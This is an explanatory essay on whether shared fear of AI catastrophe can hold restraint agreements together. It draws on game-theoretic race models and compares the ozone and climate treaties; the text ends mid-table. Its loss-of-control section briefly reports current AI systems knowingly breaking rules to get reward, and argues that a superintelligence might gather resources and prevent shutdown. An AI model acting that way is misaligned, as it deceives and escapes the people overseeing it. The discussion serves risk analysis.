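# Can shared fear of AI catastrophe outweigh the gains that restraint would give up?

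## What does it mean to say that shared fear can hold an agreement together?

A restraint regime is a set of formal or informal rules under which several states or companies hold back from a technology or activity they could pursue. Some have lasted for decades, such as the phase-out of chemicals that were thinning the ozone layer and the limits Washington and Moscow put on their nuclear missiles. Others collapsed early or never constrained anyone much.

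In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field that matters economically or militarily. The ban would last until the public supported the work and scientists broadly agreed that it could proceed safely. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, objected that an American halt would give China an enormous advantage (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*). The dispute is largely about whether fear of a common disaster can outweigh gains of that size.

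The word "regime" comes from the study of international relations. Krasner (1982), in *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences*, defined it as the principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures on which the expectations of those involved converge, and most scholars still start from that definition. A regime does not need a signed treaty. Levy, Young and Zürn, surveying research on environmental agreements, also count informal norms as part of a regime.

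A small example illustrates the other basic terms. Twenty households on a dry, wooded hillside agree not to burn their garden waste in summer. Each has to haul its waste to the dump instead, and the afternoons this takes are its *forgone gain*, which is what a party expects to lose in wealth, power or security by keeping to the restraint. Fire is a *shared danger* because it would destroy every house on the hill, including the house of whoever lit it. *Durability* is how long the rule constrains what people do, which may be much less time than it officially stays in force.

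### Two explanations for a regime that lasts

Households on a hillside might go thirty summers without a bonfire for either of two reasons. They may give up little by not burning their waste, because the dump is close and most of them keep a compost heap anyway. Or hauling the waste may be a real nuisance that they put up with because they fear a wildfire more. If the dump closes, the bonfires should start again in the first case, whereas in the second, people who fear the fire enough will drive to the next town. Because the expected gains from AI are very large, past restraint that required little sacrifice offers little encouragement that restraint on AI would last.

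After a state gives up a technology, it is hard to tell whether it feared the risks or expected to lose little. Matthijs Maas argues in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that when a state drops a promising technology because of its risks, later observers tend to conclude that the technology would never have worked and that the state knew it. Maas's possible examples of restraint include nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological weapons and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered. Maas also concedes that in some cases the people in charge did think the technology unworkable or too expensive. Telling the two motives apart therefore requires evidence of what the parties expected at the time.

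Conscience is another possible motive for restraint. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone passed up substantial value because of harms that would not directly fall on them. The shared-danger explanation does not require conscience, since a party that cares only about its own safety has enough reason to hold back.

### The condition each party has to meet

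The shared-danger explanation rests on a comparison that every party makes for itself, taking the conduct of the others as given. Restraint pays if

**Δp × L > G + R**

Here Δp is how much the party's own restraint lowers the chance of disaster, and L is the loss it would suffer in the disaster. G is the gain it gives up. R is the harm that its restraint lets unrestrained rivals do to it, which is zero if everyone holds back. All four are beliefs, because a government acts on the danger it perceives, whatever the real danger.

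In an invented example, two states can each build a machine worth 60 to its owner, and each would lose 1,000 in a disaster. The chance of disaster is 2 percent if neither builds, 12 percent if one does and 14 percent if both do. A state that holds back while the other builds loses a further 50 because its rival is now stronger.

If the rival holds back, a state's own restraint keeps the chance of disaster at 2 percent instead of 12. If the disaster would be a loss of 1,000, that reduction is worth 100, which is more than the forgone gain of 60, so the state should hold back. If the rival builds, restraint lowers the chance only from 14 percent to 12. That is worth 20, which is less than the forgone gain of 60 plus a harm of 50, so the state should build, even though its view of the disaster is the same in both cases.

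The size of the danger thus matters little when a party cannot do much about it. If an eleventh developer joins ten that are already at work, the chance of disaster might rise from 30 percent to 30.1 percent. If the newcomer would gain 60 by building and lose 1,000 in a disaster, restraint is worth only 1 to it. Making the disaster ten times worse raises that to 10, so the newcomer can be terrified and still build. The loss would have to exceed 60,000 before restraint was worth more than building, even if holding back exposed the newcomer to no harm from rivals.

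A party may even believe that its restraint makes the worst outcome more likely. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) imagine a United States that believes it would have a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it built one. If it abstains, it believes there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one, leading either to the same loss of control or to Chinese military dominance, which it considers equally bad. A government with those beliefs would build one, even though it fully accepts that the technology could end human life.

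### Prisoner's dilemma, coordination game, trust dilemma

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has names for the situations this condition can produce. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each party does better by breaking the restraint whatever the others do, though all would be better off if all kept it. In a *coordination game*, each party prefers to keep the restraint as long as it expects the others to keep it. Roussel and colleagues illustrate coordination with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart, so each does best to go where the other goes. A *trust dilemma* is a coordination game in which the worst outcome for a party is to be the only one keeping the restraint, so doubt about whether the other side will keep it can start a race.

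The table shows one state's expected result in the invented two-state example, first with a gain of 60 and then 110.

| What the two states do | Gain of 60: trust dilemma | Gain of 110: prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | −20 | −20 |
| This state builds, the rival holds back | −60 | −10 |
| Both build | −80 | −30 |
| This state holds back, the rival builds | −170 | −170 |

When the gain is 60, mutual restraint is the best available result, and a state that is sure its rival will hold back has no reason to cheat. When the gain is 110, building is better whatever the rival does, so both states end at −30 instead of the −20 they would get from mutual restraint. The danger is the same in both columns, so the larger gain alone changes one game into the other.

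In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) illustrates the trust dilemma with Rousseau's stag hunt. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they eat well, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the rest get nothing. A hunter who doubts the others goes for the rabbit, and voicing those doubts makes the others more likely to leave too. Jervis thought that the fear of being exploited drives states apart more than anything else. This is a problem for the shared-danger explanation, because a common disaster makes a general breakdown worse for everyone but doesn't make a state safer if its rival cheats.

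The kind of help the parties need also depends on which game they are in. Parties to a prisoner's dilemma need someone to punish cheats, while in a trust dilemma it may be enough for each side to see that the other is keeping its word. In slides on climate negotiations, the economist Scott Barrett (2016) called the international system very bad at enforcement and very good at coordination. He was complaining that negotiators kept treating the climate as a prisoner's dilemma.

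*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* describes an AI case that resembles the stag hunt. Its author, Carlsmith, works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity. In his example, a country puts the risk of human extinction at 50 percent if it builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its competitor does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. If the competitor is rushing anyway, getting there first lowers the risk and leaves a better world if people survive. But if the competitor is holding back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, and it is easy to believe that no advantage is worth that.

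Carlsmith adds a case that neither game covers, a government that thinks the danger is imaginary. Such a government will rush no matter what it expects others to do, and it would not want an agreement under which everyone slowed down.

### Three fears that people run together

Someone who calls advanced AI frightening may be afraid of the technology itself, of a rival who has it, or of a third party who gets hold of it, and these fears motivate different responses.

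Fear of the technology itself is fear of harm it would cause no matter who owned it. This fear enters the condition as L for every party, and it is the only one of the three fears that gives each party a reason to hold back.

Fear of a rival who has the technology counts in favour of building, so it enters on the other side, as R. If it is strong enough, it also cancels the effect of a shared danger. Krasner noted that regimes have no role where states care only about the difference between their own fortunes and those of others. Such a state would not mind a disaster that harmed both sides equally.

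This fear can restrain a builder indirectly. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, argue that if other states see American AI as a severe enough threat, they may become more likely to take extreme preventive action, even if the shift in power they fear is technically impossible. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could lower that risk by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten others. A government that follows this advice is responding to the prospect of an attack, so its motive for restraint is only as strong as its rivals' ability to strike. But war itself can be a shared danger, above all between nuclear powers. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, accordingly treat war as a separate danger from being overtaken and from losing control.

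Governments may share a fear that third parties will misuse AI, for example that a terrorist group will use it to invent a biological weapon. This gives them good reason to guard the technology and keep it from others, but much less reason to give it up themselves. Some will want better AI to defend against the terrorists.

### Loss of control

Fear of AI itself is mostly fear of *loss of control*, in which AI systems pursue aims their makers did not intend and people can no longer correct or stop them. The argument starts from training, in which developers reward behaviour that stands in for what they want. Capable systems often find unintended ways to collect the reward, and Rendall and colleagues point to current systems that knowingly broke rules to get it. Training also does not settle why a system behaves well, so the system may behave differently once it is in use. A superintelligence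 with the wrong aims would have reason to gather resources and to prevent anyone from switching it off, since both would help with almost any aim. It could harm people without hating them; Stephen Hawking compared humanity's position to that of ants whose hill lies where an engineer means to build a reservoir. A superintelligence's developers would be in no better position than anyone else. Katzke and Futerman argue that those who want to race for superintelligence want it because it could overpower any military, but that such a system could overpower its owner's military too. People disagree about how likely any of this is. Rendall and colleagues say it is uncertain whether a superintelligence's aims would conflict with human ones, and they cite the political scientist James Fearon, who asks how anyone can usefully define something that by hypothesis nobody can yet conceive of.

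### Signing and keeping

Parties can sign an agreement at one favourable moment, but for shared fear to hold it together for decades, that fear has to outweigh the gains given up for every important party in every year. *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club*, drawing on earlier work by Hovi and colleagues, distinguishes three incentives that an effective treaty needs: to ratify with deep commitments, to stay in, and to comply.

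The gain that a state gives up through restraint may grow. In the invented example, restraint is worth 100 to a state that trusts its rival, and the state gives up a gain of 60. If that gain rises by 5 percent a year, it passes 100 after eleven years, and the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma even though the danger hasn't changed.

The fear may also fade. If ministers come to believe that building would add five points of risk instead of ten, restraint is worth only 50, less than the gains it gives up. Successful restraint can itself weaken the fear. Rendall and colleagues observe that because nuclear war has not happened, states and societies behave as if deterrence will work forever. Ministers also change, and Jervis stressed that even leaders attached to the existing order cannot bind their successors. For AI, Carlsmith doubts that a halt could easily last several decades, because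 many actors might build dangerous systems, limits on research into algorithms are hard to verify, and a new government might pull out.

Scholars disagree about whether rules can sustain a regime through such a period. Susan Strange, the best-known critic of the concept, thought regimes are easily upset when bargaining power or perceived national interest shifts. On that view, the rules only reflect the power and interests that produced them and have no effect of their own. Krasner, by contrast, thought the members of a true regime accept a loss now because they expect others to do the same for them later.

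Years without a serious test cannot show whether shared fear can hold an agreement together. In *Theories of international regimes*, Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger distinguish a regime's effectiveness, which includes how far members follow the rules at a given time, from its robustness, which is how well it lasts when circumstances turn against it. Every member may be complying with a regime that would collapse the first time they were seriously tempted to break its rules.

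## When does fear of a common disaster turn a race into cooperation?

A disaster that everyone fears may still be only the second-worst outcome for each party. *Why Nations Cooperate* (Stein, 1990) reprints a theory from 1982 that depends on whether the disaster is each party's worst outcome. Two drivers who reach a crossing at the same moment both regard a collision as the worst outcome. Each would like to go first, but once a rule lets the car on the right go first, neither gains by breaking it. Stein called this a dilemma of common aversions. An agreement that solves such a dilemma enforces itself, because a party that breaks it hurts itself at once. One example is the use of English in international air traffic control.

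Herders who share a pasture all lose if they overgraze it, but each herder does even worse by holding back his own animals while the neighbours' animals eat everything. Stein therefore grouped the shared pasture with the prisoner's dilemma. In both, an agreement has to define cheating and the parties have to watch for it, as Washington and Moscow did under their arms treaties.

Governments deciding about superintelligence could resemble the drivers if they fear losing control of it more than a rival's victory, or the herders if they fear the rival's victory more. They could also be in a trust dilemma. Stein thought trust dilemmas were easy to resolve because each party only needs to know what the other wants. Jervis was less hopeful. He argued that many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe, a problem known as the security dilemma, so two states that want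 only to be left alone can still end up in an arms race.

Jervis also argued that cooperation is more likely when a state can survive being cheated, because it then has time to see what its rival does before it responds. Opponents of a crash programme to build the American hydrogen bomb thought the United States had a large enough lead to be safe even if the Soviet Union pulled ahead, while advocates thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly mean catastrophe. Jervis thought cooperation is also easier when defence has the advantage over attack and other states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. By these standards, a superintelligence that could disarm a rival before the rival could react would be a very bad case for cooperation.

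Some governments never consider mutual restraint. Jervis cites a British army memorandum of 1903 about a possible railway race with Russia near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared what would happen if Britain built alone, if Russia built alone and if both built, but left out the possibility that neither would.

### An early model of the race

Mathematical work on AI races goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses how cautious to be, from 0 to 1. The team with the highest skill minus caution wins. The winner's caution is also the chance that its AI works safely, so a winner with a caution of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

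In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. The value it puts on a rival's success depends on enmity. At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows how skilled anyone is, each chooses a caution level of μ divided by the product of its enmity and the number of teams, up to a maximum of 1, where μ is the highest skill a team can have. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, caution is 0.5, so half of all races end in disaster. With five teams, 80 percent do. If the two hostile teams learn each other's skill, the risk rises from 50 to 67 percent, because a leader with a rival close behind becomes less cautious to stay ahead.

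If enmity drops to 0.5, the two teams that don't know their skill both take full precautions and the risk disappears. At that level, each team rates its rival's success halfway between its own success and a disaster. Enmity in these equations therefore reflects fear of disaster as well as dislike of the rival. A team can have low enmity because it likes its rival or because it thinks a disaster would be far worse than losing. So enough fear of a common disaster can make this race safe even if the teams like each other no better than before.

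### Pausing or racing

Roussel and colleagues adapted this approach to a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning an agreed halt for a set time or until stated conditions are met. Their model has two states, a leader and a laggard. Each chooses once, either to pause or to race. Five quantities decide what they do:

- Δ is the capability gap, or how far the leader is ahead in such things as computing power, research and wealth. It is 0 when the two are level.
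- W is the winner's advantage, or how much better off the first to build a superintelligence is than the one who comes second. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, so if W is 1 the loser gets nothing.
- C is the cost of a superintelligence that nobody controls, which both states pay whoever built it. If C is 3, the disaster is three times as bad as a safe win is good.
- s is the level of safety. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, so a racing state that wins has a 15 percent chance of causing the disaster.
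- σ is technological uncertainty. The larger it is, the less a lead in capability settles who wins.

Racing also makes a state faster. Roussel and colleagues set the size of this boost at B = (1 − s)/σ, which is 1.5 if σ is 0.1. If two rivals are equal and one races while the other pauses, a boost of 1.5 raises the racing state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent.

These quantities determine which of four situations, which the paper calls worlds, the two states end up in. In Safe Harmony, both pause. In Preemption, both race, even if they know this may ruin them. In Trust, they face a trust dilemma, so a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races.

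### How bad the disaster has to be

Roussel and colleagues derive two thresholds for the leader. It keeps a pause that its rival is also keeping if

**C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^−B) × P(lose) − 1**

and it pauses alone, while its rival races, if

**C ≥ sW/(1 − s) × (e^B − 1) × P(lose) − 1**

In both formulas, e is the constant 2.718, and P(lose) is the leader's chance of losing when both states make the same choice. The laggard's thresholds use the same formulas but with the laggard's chance of losing, which is higher.

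For equal rivals, P(lose) is 0.5. If the winner takes all and σ is 0.1, the threshold for a joint pause is 6.67 × 0.777 × 0.5 − 1, or about 1.6. The threshold for pausing alone is 5.67 × 3.48 × 0.5 − 1, or about 8.9. Each state will therefore keep a mutual pause if it thinks the disaster is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, but it will pause while the other races only if it thinks the disaster is almost nine times as bad.

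Roussel and colleagues graph their results, but their equations also give one state's expected result at different levels of fear. The figures below are for equal rivals in a winner-take-all race.

| What the two states do | C = 1 | C = 2 | C = 5 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| This state races, the rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.08 | −0.53 |
| Both race | 0.28 | 0.13 | −0.33 | −1.08 |
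| This state pauses, the rival races | 0.06 | −0.06 | −0.43 | −1.04 |

At C = 1, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma, since each does better by racing whatever the other does. At C = 2 and C = 5, they are in a trust dilemma. At C = 10, each does better by pausing even if the other races.

Within the trust dilemma, a state that fears catastrophe more also needs less trust in its rival. At C = 2, pausing is the better choice only if the state is at least about 79 percent sure that its rival will pause too. At C = 5, about 20 percent is enough. The effect of fear is therefore gradual, and two states that are only just afraid enough to want a mutual pause could lose it over a small suspicion.

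Reducing the winner's advantage, W, has much the same effect as increasing fear. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, the threshold for a joint pause drops from 1.6 to about 0.8, and the threshold for pausing alone drops from 8.9 to about 5.9. There are reasons to doubt that the first to build a superintelligence would take everything, and if W is well below 1, states need much less fear to hold back.

More technological uncertainty also helps cooperation. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2. In the model's equations, σ measures how much luck decides the race, and a state has less reason to take risks for speed when speed matters less to the outcome. Roussel and colleagues instead describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, and suggest that neither side will rush to build something that may be unattainable. But in their equations, one of the two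 states always wins.

### When one state is ahead

A lead makes the leader more willing to pause and the laggard less willing. Suppose the gap is 0.2 and σ is 0.1, so the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both made the same choice. The leader then pauses even against a racing rival once C reaches about 1.4, because it is likely to win anyway and racing would mostly add the risk that its own victory ends in disaster.

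The laggard starts with a 12 percent chance of winning. If it races while the leader pauses, that chance rises to 38 percent, so it will join the pause only if C is at least about 3.6. If C is between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader fears disaster enough to pause but the laggard does not, and the two are in Subversion. The leader's caution then makes a less careful rival more likely to win.

Roussel and colleagues think rivals are most tempted to race when they are nearly equal. By their formulas, though, a mutual pause becomes possible between equals when the level of fear, C, reaches 1.6, compared with 3.6 between unequal rivals. But mistrust can still start a race between equals until C reaches 8.9. Between unequal rivals, once C is above 3.6, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard's best response is to pause too.

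### What if they think the danger is smaller?

These results all assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of disaster. Roussel and colleagues based the figure on surveys of AI researchers, and they note that median estimates for human extinction alone are often closer to 5 percent. Many people in government would put the risk lower still.

One assumption in the model makes this disagreement look less important than it is. The same number, 1 − s, sets both the risk a racing state takes and the speed it gains. In the model, a government that thinks racing carries a 1 percent risk therefore also gains hardly any speed from it, and so has hardly any temptation to race. As the risk falls from 15 percent to 5 and then to 1, the threshold for a joint pause between equals rises only from 1.6 to 2.9 and then to 3.8, and it never goes above 4.

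But a minister who thinks the danger is exaggerated has no reason to think that racing is slow. A rival that stops work for two years falls two years behind whether or not the technology is dangerous. The last two columns below therefore keep the speed boost at 1.5 and lower only the believed risk. Roussel and colleagues did not do this, so these columns are a new calculation with their formulas, again for equal rivals and W = 1.

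| Believed risk from racing | C needed for a joint pause, speed tied to risk | C needed for a joint pause, same speed | C needed to pause alone, same speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 percent | 1.6 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 5 percent | 2.9 | 6.8 | 32 |
| 1 percent | 3.8 | 38 | 171 |

A government that puts the risk of disaster at 1 percent would keep a pause, even if it knew its rival was keeping it too, only if it thought the disaster was at least 38 times as bad as winning is good. It might well think that if the disaster were human extinction, but is much less likely to if it imagines loss of control as a serious accident from which people would recover.

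In all three rows where the speed stays the same, a joint pause requires the believed risk multiplied by C + 1, the distance between winning and disaster, to be about 0.39. A high estimate of the damage can therefore make up for a low estimate of the probability, but the damage has to grow very large very quickly as the probability falls. A government that puts the risk at 15 percent is in practice playing a different game from one that puts it at 1 percent, even if both describe the disaster in the same words.

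### What a pause gives up in the model

In the model, each state also gives up very little by joining a mutual pause. After the pause, one of the two states still builds a superintelligence, this time safely, and each keeps its original chance of being the one that does. A state loses only the better chance it would have had by cheating.

States would give up more under a ban that kept superintelligence from being built at all. A state that broke such a ban would be certain to win the race but would face the same 15 percent risk of disaster. If W is 1 and the state thinks a world without superintelligence is halfway between defeat and victory, it keeps the ban only if C is at least 2.3. If it thinks such a world is no better than defeat, C has to be at least 5.7. Both figures also come from a new calculation using Roussel and colleagues' payoffs. They suggest that fear strong enough to sustain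 a temporary halt may be too weak to sustain a permanent one.

### Does the temptation create its own danger?

Katzke and Futerman argue that fear will be greatest where the prize is greatest. They ask what else would have to be true if two assumptions that advocates of a race already make are correct: that the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about survival.

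For a lead in AI to be decisive, AI would have to improve so fast that no rival could catch up or intervene in time. Such a sudden jump would also leave its makers very little time to learn to control the result. A superintelligence would have to cancel out nuclear deterrence too, and that prospect gives a nuclear-armed rival a strong reason to attack the project before it is finished. The rival might steal the work instead, in which case the race produces no lead, but if security is too good for theft, an attack becomes more tempting.

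A state that avoided both dangers would still have given enormous power to the few people in charge of the system. Katzke and Futerman doubt that American democracy would survive this, even though defending democracy was supposed to be the reason for racing.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that a race is a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both build. If only one builds, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should therefore hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too. This is why they think inspections could be good enough even if they were far from perfect.

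But the payoffs are illustrative, and the conclusion depends on the gap between 10 and 2. The model of Roussel and colleagues gave 79 percent for moderate fear and 20 percent for greater fear, compared with 11 percent with Katzke and Futerman's numbers. A decisive advantage also makes it worse to be the only one who held back. Katzke and Futerman show convincingly that the prize and the danger grow together, but they don't show that the danger grows faster. In their example, the United States builds a superintelligence because it is more afraid that China will.

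Their argument also has little force for a government that expects AI to bring large but gradual gains, because such a government has no special reason to expect the dangers of a sudden leap. Katzke and Futerman accept that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because civilian and military uses are so hard to tell apart. They put their hopes in an agreement about superintelligence alone.

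### A case for expecting a race

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, are less optimistic. Their study for RAND, an American research organisation, concerns artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which they define as AI that can stand in for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. Two countries each develop it at a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to succeed gets A and the second gets B. If either accelerates, both pay a shared cost c, which stands for the risk of catastrophe. A country at the normal pace has a chance x, below one half, of beating a country that accelerates. The two are in a prisoner's dilemma if

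**(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c**

and in a coordination game if c is larger.

Suppose that coming first is worth 100 and coming second 40, and that a careful country has a 20 percent chance of beating an accelerating one. The left side is then 0.3 × 60, or 18. If c stands for a 15 percent chance of disaster, the damage must exceed 120 for cooperation to be stable, but if it stands for a 1 percent chance, the damage must exceed 1,800. This model is just as sensitive to disputed probabilities.

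Abraham and colleagues' model differs from that of Roussel and colleagues in what a country can achieve alone. Roussel and colleagues assume that a careful state prevents the disaster if it wins, so a sufficiently frightened state will pause even while its rival races. In Abraham and colleagues' model, both countries pay the cost as soon as one of them accelerates, whoever wins. A country whose rival is accelerating can do nothing about the danger, so it does better to accelerate too, no matter how frightened it is.

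The second assumption is safer if the loser of a race can go on to build its own dangerous system. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that they left this possibility out. If it is realistic, fear can support an agreement between rivals who expect each other to comply, but it cannot make either rival stop first.

Abraham and colleagues think that incentives currently favour acceleration. Cooperation would require both countries to believe that the danger outweighs the prize, and to have some way of checking on each other. But they did not measure c or the value of coming first, so their formula gives the conditions for a prisoner's dilemma without establishing that the United States and China are in one. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also published by RAND, Root (2026) likewise found that including cumulative risks in a race game could create conditions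 for cooperation.

### Does it help to play more than once?

A government can usually change its AI policy each year in response to what its rival did the year before. Game theorists have long known that such responses can sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. If the players expect to keep meeting indefinitely and care enough about the future, each can deter the other from defecting by threatening to stop cooperating.

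AGI complicates this, because its arrival ends the game. Abraham and colleagues therefore modelled a race in which AGI has some chance of arriving each round, and each country earns ordinary returns from its AI industry until it does. If c is 10 in the numerical example above, the temptation to accelerate exceeds the shared cost by 8. With a 10 percent chance of AGI each round, a careful country needs ordinary returns only about 0.9 per round higher than it would get by accelerating alone. With a 50 percent chance, it needs returns 8 per round higher. Restraint therefore becomes harder to maintain as AGI gets closer, unless fear grows as well.

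The result also depends on careful development paying better than accelerating in the meantime. If accelerating brings in more money every year, as well as a better chance of coming first, the extra income adds to the temptation.

Abraham and colleagues also tried a harsher rule, under which one breach makes both countries accelerate for good. If AGI is unlikely in any one round, mutual care can last under this rule as long as it leaves both countries better off than mutual acceleration would. But a country that wins decisively has no later round to worry about. Stein had already doubted that repetition would help sustain security agreements much in general, because states can disappear and the stakes are so high that fear of exploitation will usually prevail.

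### Two states with one mind each

In these models, both states believe the same things about the danger. This assumption matters a great deal, and Abraham and colleagues and Roussel and colleagues all suggest relaxing it in later work. Suppose two equal rivals agree that a disaster would be ten times as bad as winning is good, but one puts the risk from racing at 15 percent and the other at 1 percent. By the thresholds in the second table, the first state pauses and the second races, whatever the other does. The less worried state then has an 82 percent chance of winning.

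More competitors generally raise the risk of disaster. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, going from two hostile teams to five raised it from 50 to 80 percent. Extra teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own skill, because then mainly the weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win in a large field.

Governments also have options other than pausing and racing, such as continuing the work with more care. Roussel and colleagues expect this to be the best policy only in very specific circumstances, but they haven't modelled it.

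Finally, these models represent each state as a single decision-maker weighing its gains against its losses, whereas real decisions come out of contests between companies, ministries and parties. Roussel and colleagues give the example of American presidential elections, which come every four years and can make a policy attractive to the party in power even if it is bad for the country in the long run. Similarly, a firm that would collect much of the prize but bear only a small part of the disaster may want to race when the country as a whole would do better to pause.

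## Why did the ozone agreement hold while climate agreements stayed weak?

Since the 1970s, governments have faced two shared dangers in the atmosphere, ozone loss and climate change, and have dealt with only the first. Both are caused by gases from useful industrial activities, which build up over decades and harm countries everywhere. Scientists warned of both, and no country could solve either alone. Yet every country has joined the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which controls ozone-destroying chemicals, and has largely stopped using them, while annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by almost 75 percent between 1990 and 2024.

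Giving up ozone-depleting chemicals was much cheaper than giving up fossil fuels. This usual explanation is mostly right, but the two treaties also differed in how much danger they would have removed.

### From a hypothesis to a treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, came into use in the 1930s as nonflammable, nontoxic refrigerants. Manufacturers later used them in air conditioners, foam and, above all, spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs drift intact into the stratosphere, where radiation breaks them apart and releases chlorine that destroys ozone. Ozone screens out ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. A 1971 estimate was that losing 1 percent of the ozone would cause 7,000 extra cases a year.

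Before anyone had measured ozone loss from CFCs, American consumers cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, and in 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned CFC propellants in all but essential uses. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), gives two reasons for the boycott: skin cancer is easy to picture, and doing without spray cans is little hardship.

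Most European governments thought the evidence too thin to justify similar rules. Their producers exported large amounts of CFCs, and Europe overtook the United States in CFC emissions after the American ban. In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, Richard Benedick (2005), the chief American negotiator, recalled that his team once came across an official European instruction drafted on the letterhead of Atochem, a French producer. American resolve had also weakened by 1982, when members of the US delegation said they would not have banned aerosols in 1977 if they had known what they had since learned.

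In 1983 the United States resumed its push for international action by asking other countries to ban CFC aerosols, as it had already done. A wider ban would have cost Americans almost nothing more. The talks stalled, and the convention that countries adopted in Vienna in March 1985 did not name any chemicals to control.

That same year, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Halley Bay in Antarctica was about 40 percent lower than in the 1960s. Chlorine there had tripled with no visible effect until it passed two parts per billion, when the ozone collapsed. No model had predicted this threshold, and American and Japanese satellites had missed the collapse because their computers rejected such low readings as errors. Researchers later built similar hidden thresholds into laboratory games about climate.

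In Montreal in September 1987, governments agreed to halve CFCs by 1998 and to freeze the use of halons, a related group of chemicals, from 1992. The 50 percent cut was a compromise between an American proposal for 95 percent and a European proposal for a freeze.

About two weeks later, an expedition to Antarctica announced the worst seasonal ozone loss yet. In March 1988 an international panel found that ozone had also declined over North America, Europe, the Soviet Union, China and Japan, and that CFCs were the cause. In London in 1990 the treaty's members agreed to eliminate CFCs by 2000. They later extended it from eight chemicals to more than ninety.

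If current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. These dates come from the 2022 assessment by the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme, cited in WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. A single year's hole is a poor guide to the trend. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992 (WMO, 2026), while the 2026 hole was the largest in a decade (ABC News, *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade*, 2026). NOAA (2026), the US ocean and weather agency, attributed the greater loss to weather and said the recovery was still on track. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research suggesting that two newer threats (space debris and leaks of ozone-depleting chemicals used as raw materials) could delay recovery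 by up to a decade.

### What the producers stood to lose

Benedick estimated that billions of dollars of investment and hundreds of thousands of jobs worldwide depended on CFCs and halons. DuPont, the largest producer, fought the first proposals for regulation, and one of its senior executives told a Senate panel that the theory of ozone depletion was purely speculative. But in 1986 DuPont supported an international freeze, and it later promised to stop production.

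Sunstein thinks the reasons for this change are still unclear but suggests several. Work on substitutes was going well, CFCs were not especially profitable, and they were bad for the company's reputation. American producers also expected to be better than foreign rivals at making the substitutes. A global ban would end sales of a mediocre product and create a market for a new one. Some Europeans suspected that American companies had already developed substitutes in secret.

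American companies had another reason to want a treaty. If the talks failed, the EPA was likely to regulate CFCs at home anyway, while foreign competitors would remain free to carry on. This made a treaty much more attractive to the American companies than it would have been if the alternative were no restrictions at all.

The size of the cut also affected its cost. According to *The Battle of Montreal* (Militello, 2019), EPA and State Department officials argued during the negotiations that industry could easily manage a 20 percent cut through recycling and conservation, but that a further 30 percent would make it worthwhile to develop substitutes. By committing to the larger cut, governments gave companies a reason to find cheaper ways to achieve it, and the eventual cost was lower than expected. Even Britain's Imperial Chemical Industries, which had done much to harden British opposition,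 came to see a commercial opportunity in the substitutes.

The ozone agreement held because CFCs were replaceable. A refrigerator keeps food just as cold with a different gas, so people could give up CFCs without giving up what they used them for.

### What the United States expected to gain

Sunstein argues that the United States led on ozone and resisted on climate because it expected to gain from the Montreal Protocol and lose from the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. The Montreal figures below come from an EPA analysis of the time, and the Kyoto figures come from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer. All are in billions of dollars, at 1985 prices for Montreal and 1990 prices for Kyoto.

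| Agreement | Benefits to the United States | Costs to the United States | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, with the other members | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
| Montreal's cuts, made by the United States alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |
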